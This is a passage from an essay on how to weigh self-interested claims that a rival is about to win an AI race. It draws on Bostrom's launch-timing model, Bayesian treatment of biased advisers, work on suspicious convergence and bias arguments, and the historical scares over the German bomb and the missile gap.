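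If the testing office writes its tests and hires its staff before the model is finished, testing might take three months instead of eight. In the worked example, this lowers p without anyone having to accept a higher risk of a flaw. So anyone who sincerely believes the window is closing has a reason to want faster reviews, and the minister could test the adviser's attitude by offering to pay for them.

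But vigilance works only if people recognise the moment to act and have enough time left when it comes. In a fast takeoff they might have only weeks, and those who had spent years preparing would have to act on whatever they knew by then.

### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped make extinction from AI an academic subject, so some readers were surprised when he argued for developing superintelligence fairly quickly. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The surgery might kill the patient at once, but waiting is also dangerous because the disease gets worse. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them.

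In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, they can expect 1,400, because everyone would then die at the rate of a healthy 20-year-old today. Launching it immediately raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 percent. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years, and falls to 33 percent if success would add only 20 years.

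Developers can also wait while researchers make the system safer. In this model, waiting is worthwhile roughly as long as another year of safety work would reduce the chance of catastrophe by more than people's ordinary chance of dying in that year, about 2.5 percent. If the initial risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it falls by half each year, the best delay is 2.6 years. When researchers make almost no progress, waiting achieves little, so launching immediately is best in the model even at some very high levels of risk.

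These results can change sharply with assumptions that have nothing to do with AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 1 percent of its value each year, it is best to launch at once. If people also value each year of life 3 percent less than the year before, it is best to wait 29 years. If, in addition, life after superintelligence is twice as good as life now, it is again best to launch at once. Someone who already knows which answer he wants can probably find defensible assumptions that produce it.

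In his more detailed models, Bostrom also considers when to do the checking. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of AGI, because researchers can then study the real thing instead of its predecessors. In eight scenarios with an initial risk of 20 percent, the best pause at that point ranged from zero to about 16 months. He summarises the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The adviser's eight months of tests would take place when the model is finished, so he wants to hurry at the stage when Bostrom thinks a delay improves safety most.

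In another version of the model, the developers don't know how risky their system is and must test it to find out. Testing improved the expected outcome in all eight scenarios and shortened the average wait in four. In one of those four, the wait fell from 6.3 years to 4.2 because developers who saw good results could launch sooner than developers who hadn't tested, though the risk rose slightly. The improvements were small, at most 3.6 percent, largely because Bostrom assumed rather weak and infrequent tests, by his account. He adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans based on the results.

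Bostrom is more doubtful about pauses in practice. If people pause too early and nothing happens, they may refuse to pause again when it would help. Work may move to less scrupulous developers. A short pause may also become permanent, because somebody can call for further delay each time the launch date arrives. He is least worried about a leading developer that uses some of its lead to take extra precautions, since this kind of pause ends when a competitor catches up. But the leads he saw in 2026 were a few months at most, which leaves little time for such precautions.

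Bostrom's analysis counts only people who are alive now. He says so openly, and says that it doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that the analysis leaves out his own concern for future generations, and that nobody should gamble with everyone's life without the consent of at least a solid majority of humanity. He also worries that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, will read the paper and find in it a justification for the race he already wants to run. The model could be right even if Amodei used it that way. The objection about future generations is more damaging, because Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that if one counts everyone who might ever live, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely.

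The right amount of haste differs even among people alive today. In Bostrom's model, the old and the sick should want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, because they are less likely to survive a delay. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), which Bostrom cites, Binder found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that people who cared only about their own survival should accept even more risk. So an executive could forecast the date correctly, estimate the risk honestly, calculate correctly, and still launch too early for everyone else.

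## How much does a convenient claim of urgency tell you?

To decide about the tests, the minister needs to know how likely the window is to close before the testers finish. The minister has to get that probability from other people, some of whom want the tests dropped. When one of them says that time is running out, the minister learns something about both the rival and the speaker. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives how much the minister should revise their beliefs about each.

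Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the window is real. Half of all advisers have a stake in scrapping the tests, whether or not the window is real. If it is real, both groups say so 90 percent of the time. If it isn't, advisers with a stake still say it is 60 percent of the time, whether through bias, exaggeration or lying, and advisers without a stake say so by mistake 10 percent of the time.

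Suppose 100 advisers have a stake and 100 do not, each in a different country. Among those with a stake, 30 live in countries where the window is real, and 27 of them say it is. Of the other 70, who live where there is no window, 42 also say there is one. Only 27 of these 69 claims are true, so hearing one raises the probability that the window is real from 30 percent to about 39 percent. Advisers without a stake make 27 true claims and 7 false ones, so hearing one of their claims raises the probability to about 79 percent.

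If the minister knows nothing about the speaker, all 103 claims count. Of these, 54 are true and 69 come from people with a stake.

| What the minister knows | Chance the window is real | Chance the speaker has a stake |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | 50% |
| A stranger makes the claim | 52% | 67% |
| The speaker has a stake | 39% | 100% |
| The speaker has no stake | 79% | 0% |
| A stranger makes the claim, and independent proof shows the window is real | 100% | 50% |
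| A stranger makes the claim, and independent proof shows it isn't | 0% | 86% |

If the window proves real, the chance that the adviser has a stake returns to 50 percent, because advisers with and without a stake report real windows equally often. The alarm therefore gives information about the adviser's motive only if it turns out to be false, and then it gives a good deal.

An adviser with a stake also may not be speaking because of it. Suppose a stake never stops anyone from making a claim they would have made without one. Then advisers with a stake would have made about 34 of their 69 claims anyway, and a critic who attributes all 69 to the stake is wrong about half of them.

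The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here it is 1.5 for a claim from an adviser with a stake (90 percent divided by 60) and 9 for a claim from one without. The first ratio depends heavily on the 60 percent, the chance that an adviser with a stake claims urgency when there is no real window, and nobody knows that figure for real advisers. If it were 30 percent, the claim would raise the chance of a real window to 56 percent. If it were 90 percent, advisers with a stake would be equally likely to make the claim whether or not the window was real, so their claims would be no evidence either way.

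Weak evidence can add up, at least in principle. If ten advisers with a stake all made the claim independently, the chance that the window is real would rise to about 96 percent. But if all ten have read the same intelligence report, their combined evidence is closer in strength to one independent claim than to ten.

### Suspicious convergence

The minister's staff became suspicious because the adviser had found a new reason for something he already wanted. Gregory Lewis (2016), in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, explains when such a coincidence should bother people. He was writing for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. In his example, Oliver tells Eleanor that giving money to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver replies that giving to the opera is best for that too.

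Lewis imagines a graph of how every option scores by two standards, such as the arts and human welfare. With no convergence, the scores are unrelated, so knowing one is no help in guessing the other. With strong convergence, the points lie on a straight line, and the best option by one standard is also the best by the other. Most real cases show weak convergence, where the points form a rough ellipse and options that do well by one standard tend to do fairly well by the other.

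Even with weak convergence, the best option by one standard is rarely the best by the other. For example, the fastest servers in tennis aren't the best players. This is partly because people make trade-offs at the extremes. Fit people can generally both run and throw better than unfit people, but an elite sprinter trains in ways that don't help with the discus. Chance also matters, because many options are nearly as good as the best one by the first standard, and one of them will probably have some other advantage that puts it ahead by the second.

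Convergence is less surprising when there are few options. If two standards are unrelated, the same option ranks first on both half the time when there are two options, and one time in a hundred when there are a hundred. Convergence is also less surprising when the standards are closely related, or when a few options are so far ahead of the rest that small differences between the standards can't change the order. Lewis objects only to the strong claim that one option is best by both standards. If Oliver had said that the opera was best for the arts and also did some good for human welfare, Eleanor would have had little reason to suspect him.

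Lewis thought effective altruists often reasoned like Oliver. Some became convinced that the far future matters more than anything else, yet went on supporting the same charities for the poor. He called this a failure of beliefs to propagate, in which people change their minds about something important but keep closely related beliefs and find new justifications for them. They said that trying to help the far future directly was too speculative, but they tended to end the argument before considering that the effect of today's poverty relief on the far future is speculative too. Lewis took this as a sign of motivated stopping, which is ending a search once it has produced the answer one wanted. He admitted having made the same arguments.

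One reader later suggested adding to his list of examples the claim that building enormous language models is good for making AI more capable and also best for making it safe.

### When the timeline changes and the advice doesn't

Lewis's argument applies to someone whose forecast has moved by decades. Suppose a strategist in 2020 expected AGI in 2060 and wanted lighter testing. By 2026 she expects it in 2029, and she still wants lighter testing. A country with forty years could train a generation of engineers or build power stations, but a country with three has to rely on roughly the people and equipment it already has. The best step is therefore probably different in the two situations.

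Keeping the same advice is more suspicious the less often an unbiased person would have kept it. Suppose a person committed to a conclusion keeps it 90 percent of the time, and the listener initially thinks the strategist is equally likely to be committed or open-minded. If the strategist had dozens of steps to choose from, an open-minded person might keep the old one 30 percent of the time, and the chance that the strategist is committed rises to 75 percent. If the only choice was between keeping the tests and dropping them, an open-minded person might keep the old advice 70 percent of the time, and the chance rises only to 56 percent.

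Advice can stay the same for good reasons when the forecast changes. If the tests are useless, a country should drop them under either forecast, and the strategist should be able to make her case without mentioning 2029. A slow step such as a treaty may also need an early start under either forecast, but an advocate who thinks it will take fifteen years needs to explain how it would help if AGI is coming in 2029.

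When someone's AGI forecast changes but their main recommendation doesn't, other parts of their plans should change. A person who really expects AGI 31 years sooner than before would probably have changed their second choice or their hiring plans, or dropped a project due to finish in 2040. The same applies when a forecast moves later. An advocate who wanted a halt when they expected AGI in 2027, and wants the same halt on the same terms now that they expect it in 2040, has not adjusted their proposal to use the extra 13 years.

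Motivated stopping is easy to spot in the adviser's case. He worked out that testing takes eight months and stopped looking for other delays. If he had wanted speed above all, he would have listed everything that slows the country down, and he might have found that connecting a data centre to the grid takes longer than the tests.

### The genetic fallacy and its limits

None of this shows that the adviser is wrong, and rejecting his claim for its source alone would be the genetic fallacy. Learning that he has a stake should lower the minister's estimate from 52 percent to 39, which is still above the initial 30 percent. A minister who ends up below 30 percent after hearing an interested adviser has treated his claim that there is a window as evidence that there isn't one. That would make sense only if interested advisers were more likely to claim a window when there was none than when there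 was one.

Lewis accepts that Oliver could be both biased and right, but he thinks facts about the arguer still count. He gives the example of an agnostic who hears the case for God from a friendly Christian apologist. The apologist may present each argument fairly and still leave a misleading impression, because she chose which arguments to present. The agnostic should discount that impression somewhat, even after finding the arguments persuasive.

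*Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, an essay on selective reporting, makes the same point with a coin that lands heads 99 percent of the time. In ten thousand flips it will land tails about a hundred times, and someone who reports only those flips can use them as true examples to show that the coin favours tails. A listener who checks the examples will find no errors, so to learn about the coin, the listener has to know how the reporter chose which flips to report.

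So a minister who resolves to judge the adviser's arguments on their merits can still go wrong. If the adviser brings five accurate but alarming reports about the rival, it matters whether he picked them from six reports or six hundred. The minister can avoid this problem by asking someone else to search, or by asking the adviser for the most reassuring report he found. Weak evidence can even count against the adviser's claim. If he has access to all the country's intelligence and badly wants to scrap the tests, yet offers only a newspaper article, there probably isn't anything better.

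Lewis allows that ignoring a partisan is sometimes reasonable, because people have limited time and the evidence left after a heavy discount may be smaller than the error in estimating the discount. But he thinks Eleanor should often keep talking to Oliver. She may be wrong about Oliver's bias, and even a biased person can know things she doesn't. She also judges his bias partly by her own view of the opera, so if she discounts everyone she thinks is biased, she will tend to entrench what she already believes.

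### Everyone can be accused

Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, uses "debunking" to mean rejecting what someone reports by attributing a bias to them, and asks how often this can keep a belief rational when other people disagree. One difficulty is that critics can find a bias to attribute to anyone. Scott Alexander, who also objected to Jessica Taylor's description of short timelines as a "scam", uses himself as the example in *Caution On Bias Arguments* (Slate Star Codex, 2019). Critics could expect him to lean conservative because he is a well-off straight white man, or just as easily expect him to lean liberal because he is an atheist Jewish psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area.

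Anyone who wants to dismiss a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive can find a motive to attribute to the forecaster, whether the date is early or late. An executive might favour early dates because they attract investors, or late ones because they keep regulators away. A safety advocate might prefer early dates because they make the work seem important, or late ones because the alternative is frightening.

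People don't judge bias evenly. Alexander describes an experiment in which partisans watched a video about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict that was meant to be neutral, and each side thought it favoured the other. People also tend to rate themselves as less biased than others. Learning about biases may not help, according to *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, because it gives people more ways to attack whatever they already dislike.

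Alexander thinks it is fair to raise a bias publicly if it is surprising news, if one can put a figure on it, or if a less biased source is available. These conditions fit the Bayesian example well. The old memo was news to the minister, and it moved the adviser from the row for strangers to the row for people with a stake, which lowered the chance of a real window from 52 percent to 39. If the minister had already known about the memo, a critic who raised it again would not have changed the estimate. A figure, such as how often the adviser's past alarms were false, would help to replace the invented 60 percent. A less biased source would be an adviser whose claim of urgency puts the chance of a real window at 79 percent.

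Alexander puts the most weight on people looking for their own biases, because they are less likely to invent biases in themselves and can respond by reading more. He thinks he may be biased against communism because many of the communists he met were nasty to him, so he looks for good communist arguments.

### Bias or expertise?

People with a stake in a question often know more about it. On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander lists pairs of people debating a question that affects one of them far more than the other. In one, a plumber and a teacher disagree about cutting teachers' pay. The teacher has more to gain from one answer but also knows more about teaching. In another, King Edward and a Jew debate whether to expel the Jews from England, and it would be monstrous to discount the Jew's opinion because of his interest in the outcome. Alexander found no clear rule for when to trust the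 affected person more and when to trust them less, and he expects people to apply whichever rule suits their side.

This problem is severe in AI because the people who know most about unreleased models usually work for the companies that sell them. If an engineer at one of these companies says the window is closing, she may have seen a result that outsiders haven't, or she may own shares, and quite possibly both are true. In the Bayesian example, the only effect of a stake was to make false alarms more common. If insiders are also better at recognising real windows, the probability that the window is real after one of them makes the claim is higher than 39 percent.

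Lewis suggests three ways to tell the two apart:

- See whether insiders do better on related questions. If AI company staff correctly anticipate how outside opinion will move, they probably know something. Todd's finding that executives forecast AI progress better than superforecasters is evidence of this kind.
- Watch which way people move as they learn more. If the best-informed people tend to leave a position, that counts against it, and against the idea that its remaining supporters have special insight.
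- Compare people who met the same two considerations in a different order. If officials who first learned about the tests' cost and then about the rival want to scrap them, while officials who learned the same facts in reverse order want to keep them, at least one group is biased.

The last of these would be hard to arrange in a ministry, and Lewis himself found a weakness in the second. He had the impression that more people moved from global poverty to far-future causes than the other way, and that those who moved were better informed. But nearly everyone hears about poverty first, while far-future causes are more obscure and mostly reach people who are already well informed. The same pattern would therefore appear even if the arguments for the far future were bad. Worry about AGI was also obscure for a long time, so the number of clever people who have come to believe in short timelines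 is weaker evidence than it looks.

Some people also defend a view because it is their job. A reader who ran the charity Giving What We Can told Lewis that she was deeply uncertain which cause was best, but that people kept asking her to make the case for fighting poverty. If the adviser's job requires him to argue for speed, he would do so whether or not the window was real. The minister then learns nothing from the fact that he makes the claim, but might learn something from the evidence he brings.

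### Claims against interest

Suppose instead that the head of the testing office, whose staff would lose their jobs, tells the minister that the rival is two years away. People in that position might admit to a real window only 60 percent of the time, and might report a window 3 percent of the time when there isn't one. The likelihood ratio is then 20, and the chance that the window is real rises from 30 percent to about 90. This is stronger evidence than the same claim from an adviser with no stake. Silence from the testing office would be much weaker evidence, lowering the chance only to about 15 percent.

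It isn't always obvious whether a claim serves the speaker's interests. An AI executive who warns that the company's own models could be dangerous risks bringing on regulation. But the warning also advertises how powerful the models are, and the executive may expect regulation to hurt smaller competitors more.

An adviser can also easily collect reluctant witnesses. If a country has 200 testers and there is no window, about six of them, or 3 percent, will still say there is one, and an adviser who wants the tests gone can quote all six. The minister should apply the 90 percent figure only to the word of a tester they would have asked anyway.

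### Where arguments about AI risk diverge

If disputes about AI came down mainly to people wanting different things, we would expect them to argue about values. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) examined what guests disagreed about when they discussed AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show popular in the technology industry. The researchers used language models to list the premises behind each conclusion, including unstated ones that the argument seemed to need. They then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and looked for the root of each disagreement, meaning the earliest conflict that didn't depend on another.

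In one pair, the computer scientist Yann LeCun said that people can control AI's behavior through its design, while the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy said that controlling superintelligence is impossible, and the rest of their disagreement followed from this difference.

In the version revised in September 2026, 40 percent of the disagreements about existential risk began with a causal premise and 26 percent with a forecast. For jobs, the figures were 38 and 48 percent. Values were the root of 11 percent of the disagreements about existential risk, 7 percent of those about jobs, and 30 percent of those in a third debate, about AI and human relationships.

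The exact shares are uncertain. The first version traced 59 percent of the disputes about jobs to causal premises, based on only 39 pairs. It traced only about 1 percent of the disputes about existential risk to values. The revised version has 7,477 existential-risk pairs, but they come from 193 conclusions, many of which appear in dozens of pairs. In both versions, though, causal premises and forecasts together account for most of the roots in both debates.

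Truong and colleagues locate the point where two arguments separate, but they make no "claims about the origins of differences in reasoning chains". Their method can't explain why each speaker took the path he did, and it doesn't require the speakers to be sincere. Motivated reasoning could easily produce the same pattern. The future opponents in Kunda's trivia experiment adjusted their beliefs about causes and facts, such as the role of luck. An adviser who wants to scrap the tests would likewise argue about how fast the rival is moving.

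The study also cannot rule out that values matter more than the speakers acknowledge. In the first version, speakers left more than 90 percent of their moral premises unstated, and the language models had to fill them in. Two people who both say that extinction would be bad may still disagree about how much risk is worth taking for a cure for cancer, without either of them mentioning it.

The revised version also compares professions. Industry leaders drew optimistic conclusions more often than academics did and pessimistic ones somewhat less often, though the second difference could fairly easily be due to chance. One would expect this pattern if their stake influenced them, but also if they understood the technology better or if pessimists avoided careers in the industry. Technical staff in industry were also less pessimistic than academics, and the same three explanations fit that result.

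The study is more useful to someone checking whether a window is real. Some of the optimists argued that advanced AI needs specialised computing infrastructure that takes years to build, so society would have time to respond. Some of the pessimists argued that capabilities were already advancing faster than safeguards. The minister can investigate how long a data centre takes to build without first deciding whose claims are motivated.

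## What did the atomic bomb and missile gap scares get wrong, and right?

Historians can check some old window claims because people eventually found out what the rival had been doing. In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Haydn Belfield describes two arms races in which the other side turned out not to be racing. He wrote for people who work on AI, and he worried that they might one day back a rush to AGI to beat a Chinese project that didn't exist. His main sources are two books, *The Doomsday Machine* by Daniel Ellsberg and *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* by Richard Rhodes, so much of his account of the 1950s is Ellsberg's recollection.

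### The German bomb

The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, urging the United States to work on an atomic bomb. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom. Szilárd thought Hitler might get the weapon first, and even a brief German monopoly could have been disastrous.

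The United States did little for two years before Roosevelt approved a programme in October 1941. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of GDP in its peak year. According to Belfield, Germany decided against a crash programme in June 1942. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the German physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and arms factories needed the workers and raw materials. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist, also couldn't guarantee that a nuclear explosion wouldn't set the atmosphere on fire.

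The German estimate of the time needed was good. Even without bombs falling on their factories, the Americans took just under four years from Roosevelt's approval to their first test in July 1945, and by then Germany had surrendered. Szilárd was right that a bomb was possible and that Germany had scientists who could attempt one, but wrong about what the German government would choose to do, which was much harder to find out from abroad.

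### Rotblat leaves

In early 1944 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat came with the British team to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the bomb. He had joined the work only to deter Hitler from using such a weapon. In *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), he explained that the size of the American effort, and the time it was taking, made him think the Germans were unlikely to finish first. *Joseph Rotblat* reproduces an interview in which he said he stayed for a while because he couldn't be sure that the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. Towards the end of 1944 he learned that they had given up on the bomb, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

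A reader's comment on Belfield's essay, that everyone at Los Alamos had the information Rotblat acted on, seems only partly true. In 1989 Rotblat told the historian Martin Sherwin that James Chadwick, the head of the British team, brought him the news in October 1944, and that Chadwick often knew such things before other people did (*Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). The date surprised Sherwin, who had thought that the first real knowledge came from an Allied mission that December and that Los Alamos heard about it much later.

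Germany had surrendered by May 1945, but the work at Los Alamos went on. Rotblat had talked to colleagues about their reasons for continuing, both before he left and long afterwards. The reason they gave most often was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let other people decide how it would be used.

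The argument about Japan may have been sound, but it was a new reason for work the scientists were already doing. It would be more convincing from a scientist who would have joined a crash programme even if Japan had been the only enemy.

### Bombers and missiles

The first Cold War gap was in bombers. From 1954 to 1957, American intelligence credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of long-range bombers, while the United States built its own fleet up to more than 2,500. According to Belfield, the Soviets had only 30 M-4 bombers in 1956 and never built more than 93, and design flaws kept them from reaching the continental United States.

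The missile gap scare followed almost at once. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American missile tests failed that year. In November the Gaither Report, a study for President Eisenhower, warned of a missile gap. Ellsberg recalled that by the summer of 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, perhaps by 1959, and thousands later in the decade. Those missiles could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to strike back.

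According to Daniel Ellsberg, a new intelligence estimate in 1961 found that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental ballistic missiles, all at one site, while the United States had about forty.

Ellsberg thought this discredited the missile estimate and also the assumption, which he and his colleagues had shared, that the Soviets were planning world conquest. The Soviets could have built many more missiles in the three years or so since their first test. If they had been planning conquest, they would hardly have passed up the only period in which a surprise missile attack might have disarmed the United States. As with Germany, the Americans had judged their rival's capabilities roughly correctly but badly misjudged its decisions. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

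### The mood at RAND

In the summer of 1958 Ellsberg, then a young economist, went to work at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force. He worked seventy hours a week, much of it reading secret studies. Researchers came and went all night, and at lunch they talked only about work. Ellsberg and another young analyst, Alain Enthoven, didn't join RAND's generous pension plan because neither thought he would live to collect it. When his former Harvard adviser accused him of selling out for a high salary, Ellsberg answered that he would do the work without pay.

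Ellsberg gave up a pension because he expected a nuclear war, so he was plainly sincere, but he was wrong. He was also getting something from the belief besides money. He called it an "enlivening burden" to know more about the danger than the generals, Congress or even the President. When he ventured an opinion in his first meeting, the strategist Herman Kahn told him he was absolutely wrong. Ellsberg was delighted to have found people who argued the way he liked to.

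The frank argument didn't expose the mistake, probably because everyone relied on the same intelligence estimates. Ellsberg wrote that the 1961 figure invalidated nearly all the classified studies he had read or worked on. Outsiders who might have questioned the estimates weren't allowed to see them.

Belfield found the atmosphere uncomfortably familiar. He had heard people in the AI risk community also say they didn't need pensions and would work for free.

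### Mistake or motive?

In both scares, people held a false belief about the rival, some institutions benefited from it, and weapons work continued after it was disproved. These are separate failures, and the false belief is poor evidence of motivated reasoning. Szilárd had kept the chain reaction secret for years, and Ellsberg had written a school essay against nuclear weapons in 1944, yet both ended up recommending weapons they had dreaded. Given Germany's lead in nuclear physics and Khrushchev's boasts, a neutral observer could easily have made the same mistakes.

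The gains from the missile gap scare are more suspicious. Some of the high forecasts came from the Air Force, which stood to receive bombers and missiles. Analysts in the Army and the Navy disagreed, and officials sidelined them. John F. Kennedy used the missile gap against the Republicans, and it is still unclear how much he believed in it. One reader asked whether arms manufacturers had manipulated RAND's analysts, and Belfield replied that Ellsberg thought so. However, the Army and the Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so their lower estimates also served their own interests. Those estimates were closer to the truth, and a critic could not have predicted that by looking only at each service's interests.

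The Manhattan Project may have had a second purpose well before Germany was beaten. Rotblat recalled that at a dinner in March 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. In the 1989 interview, Rotblat remembered a weaker statement, that this was one purpose of the project. In either version, Groves had a reason to continue that didn't depend on Germany.

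When a programme continues after the belief behind it has proved false, that is the best evidence of motive, because something other than the belief must be sustaining it. The United States didn't slow its missile programme when it learned there was no gap. Belfield thinks stopping a crash programme is probably harder than not starting one, and gives biological weapons as an example. President Nixon announced the end of the American programme in 1969. Soviet leaders wrongly assumed the United States would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, and went on to run the largest biological weapons programme in history. Belfield attributes much of the difference to the officials, soldiers and industries that had a stake in the Soviet programme and the power to lobby for its growth.

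Even so, there can be good reasons to continue a programme after its first justification fails. The Soviets did begin a large missile build-up about five years after the Americans began theirs. An American planner in 1961 might have continued the programme because he expected the Soviet build-up, but he should then have stopped claiming that the United States was already behind.

### How secrecy kept the scares going

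When Rotblat asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file of allegations that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that dates and conversations in it were false. The chief conceded that the file was worthless, but still ordered Rotblat not to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. Ellsberg adds that officials threatened Rotblat with deportation to keep him quiet, but Rotblat doesn't mention this in his own account of the order.

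His colleagues therefore neither heard the news about Germany nor saw someone act on it. In 1961 officials gave the estimate that refuted the missile gap a classification above Top Secret, so most people who had heard the alarm could not read the correction, and a false alarm lasts longer when that happens.

Ellsberg also blamed the way secrecy affected people with access, writing that "My clearances had been my undoing". Secret estimates feel more authoritative than public ones, and analysts who reject them risk losing their access and their careers.

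Disclosure eventually came, but it caused problems too. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, a senior defence official, signalled in a speech that the US government knew there was no gap. Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin four days earlier, and the Soviets took the speech as a deliberate humiliation. They responded with two nuclear tests, including the largest in history. Belfield suggests that the episode may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. He isn't against all secrecy, but he told one reader that he advises being careful about it, especially when someone says there is a race but can't show the evidence.

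### Were they wrong to act?

Some of Belfield's readers thought he had judged the scientists with hindsight. One argued that people who are very uncertain about an enemy should weigh the possible outcomes rather than just be sceptical, and that in 1939 those outcomes included a Nazi monopoly on nuclear weapons. Belfield largely agreed. He had already written in the essay that the scientists were arguably right to join, given what they knew. In his reply, he said that accurate information in 1942 or 1943 would have been very useful, and that he found it striking that the build-ups continued when it finally came.

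The criticism seems best directed at the failure to reassess the threat, rather than at the decision to start a bomb programme. Even if Szilárd had thought there was only one chance in ten that Hitler would get the bomb first, starting could still have been sensible, because the harm would have been so great. But the same reasoning would have required him to revise that estimate as evidence came in, and to stop when it became too low to justify the work. Another reader suggested that the lesson was to keep checking that the race is still on. Belfield replied that the United States and Germany had been in a race of sorts until 1942, but not an intense one.

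Another objection is that Belfield chose two cases in which people overestimated a rival. He mentions cases of underestimation, but his conclusions don't take them into account. For example, American analysts expected the Soviets to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets did it in four years, with extensive help from spies. Underestimating a rival can also be convenient, since people in a country with a monopoly would like to think it will last.

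Belfield conceded that his essay was inadequate evidence of a general pattern. He wanted to give machine learning researchers a memorable story, so that someone about to back a crash programme would stop and ask, "wait am I in an Ellsberg situation?" He suspected that overestimates of rivals are more common than underestimates, because fear and the hope of funding both encourage them, but he called this an open question.

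The story is a good enough reason to spend money finding out what a rival is doing, but not to assume that the rival is doing nothing.

False alarms are also hard to count, because an alarm can look false when the response to it worked. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* grants that costly American policies might have prevented nuclear disaster, and that this is hard to prove or disprove. That explanation doesn't fit Belfield's two cases well. The Manhattan Project was secret and played no part in Germany's decision, and by his account the Soviets decided against a large missile force in 1958, the year the United States first successfully tested an ICBM.

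### Do leaders see windows that aren't there?

Political scientists have studied many more cases, which they call "windows". Stephen Van Evera, in *Causes of War* (1999), defines a window as a period when a state's relative strength is declining or about to decline, so that acting now looks better than acting later. This use of the word dates from the 1970s, when Americans feared that new Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy American missiles in their silos. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, concluded in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that the United States had seriously overestimated the Soviet missiles and that this window "never existed".

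Van Evera thinks that is typical. He argues that windows have been far more common in leaders' minds than in reality, and that many preventive wars, perhaps most, were disasters for the side that started them. A state starts a preventive war because it fears being weaker later. One common mistake may be to assume that the later fight is certain. An essay from the Carnegie Council points out that conflicts often cool with time, and enemies sometimes become allies.

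Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 shows that a real window can also lead to disaster. Japan briefly had the stronger navy in the Pacific, but the Americans were building far more ships, and under an American embargo Japan would run out of oil within two years at most. Japan really was about to lose the option of going to war, but the war would be against a country with about ten times its industrial power. Its leaders gave themselves a deadline of a few weeks, and when someone proposed further analysis in October, the army chief of staff said they couldn't spare four or five days. Van Evera found no sign that the top policy group ever seriously discussed whether Japan could win.

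He contrasts this with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. For the first three days, most of President Kennedy's advisers found the case for bombing the Soviet missiles compelling. They developed the naval quarantine option on the fourth day, and took twelve days to see the promise of the offer that ended the crisis, a pledge not to invade Cuba. If Kennedy had had to decide in three days, he might well have started a war. This is only one crisis, but unlike the laboratory experiments on time pressure, it involved experienced people making a real decision.

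Leaders do seem to act on windows, not just talk about them. The United States more than tripled its military spending between 1950 and 1954. Officials advised caution while they thought the country was weak, and favoured tougher policies from Berlin to Korea once they thought it was strong. People using a window only as an excuse would have wanted the same policy throughout. Eisenhower wondered privately in 1953 whether he had a duty to start a war at the best available moment. He didn't start one, and Van Evera counts this as a failed prediction of his theory.

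Some leaders do use windows as an excuse. Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, warns that a state may start a purely aggressive war and then justify it by pointing to a rising adversary. This makes Hitler's case hard to judge. Van Evera treats the windows Hitler described as a major cause of his wars, and says they explain his attacks in the west better than his ideology does. But he also says Hitler relied heavily on such arguments to win over sceptical generals in 1939, and speeches meant to persuade them aren't reliable evidence of what Hitler believed.

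Van Evera describes Richard Ned Lebow's *Windows of Opportunity: Do States Jump Through Them?* (1984) as somewhat sceptical that they do. Levy points out that Lebow looked more at states that enjoyed a military advantage than at states that feared losing one, which limits the comparison. A country may leave an advantage unused for years and still panic when it is about to lose it. Lebow later joined Janice Gross Stein in criticising deterrence theory for assuming that adversaries look for opportunities to attack, as Ellsberg's colleagues had assumed about the Soviets.

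### Is there a base rate?

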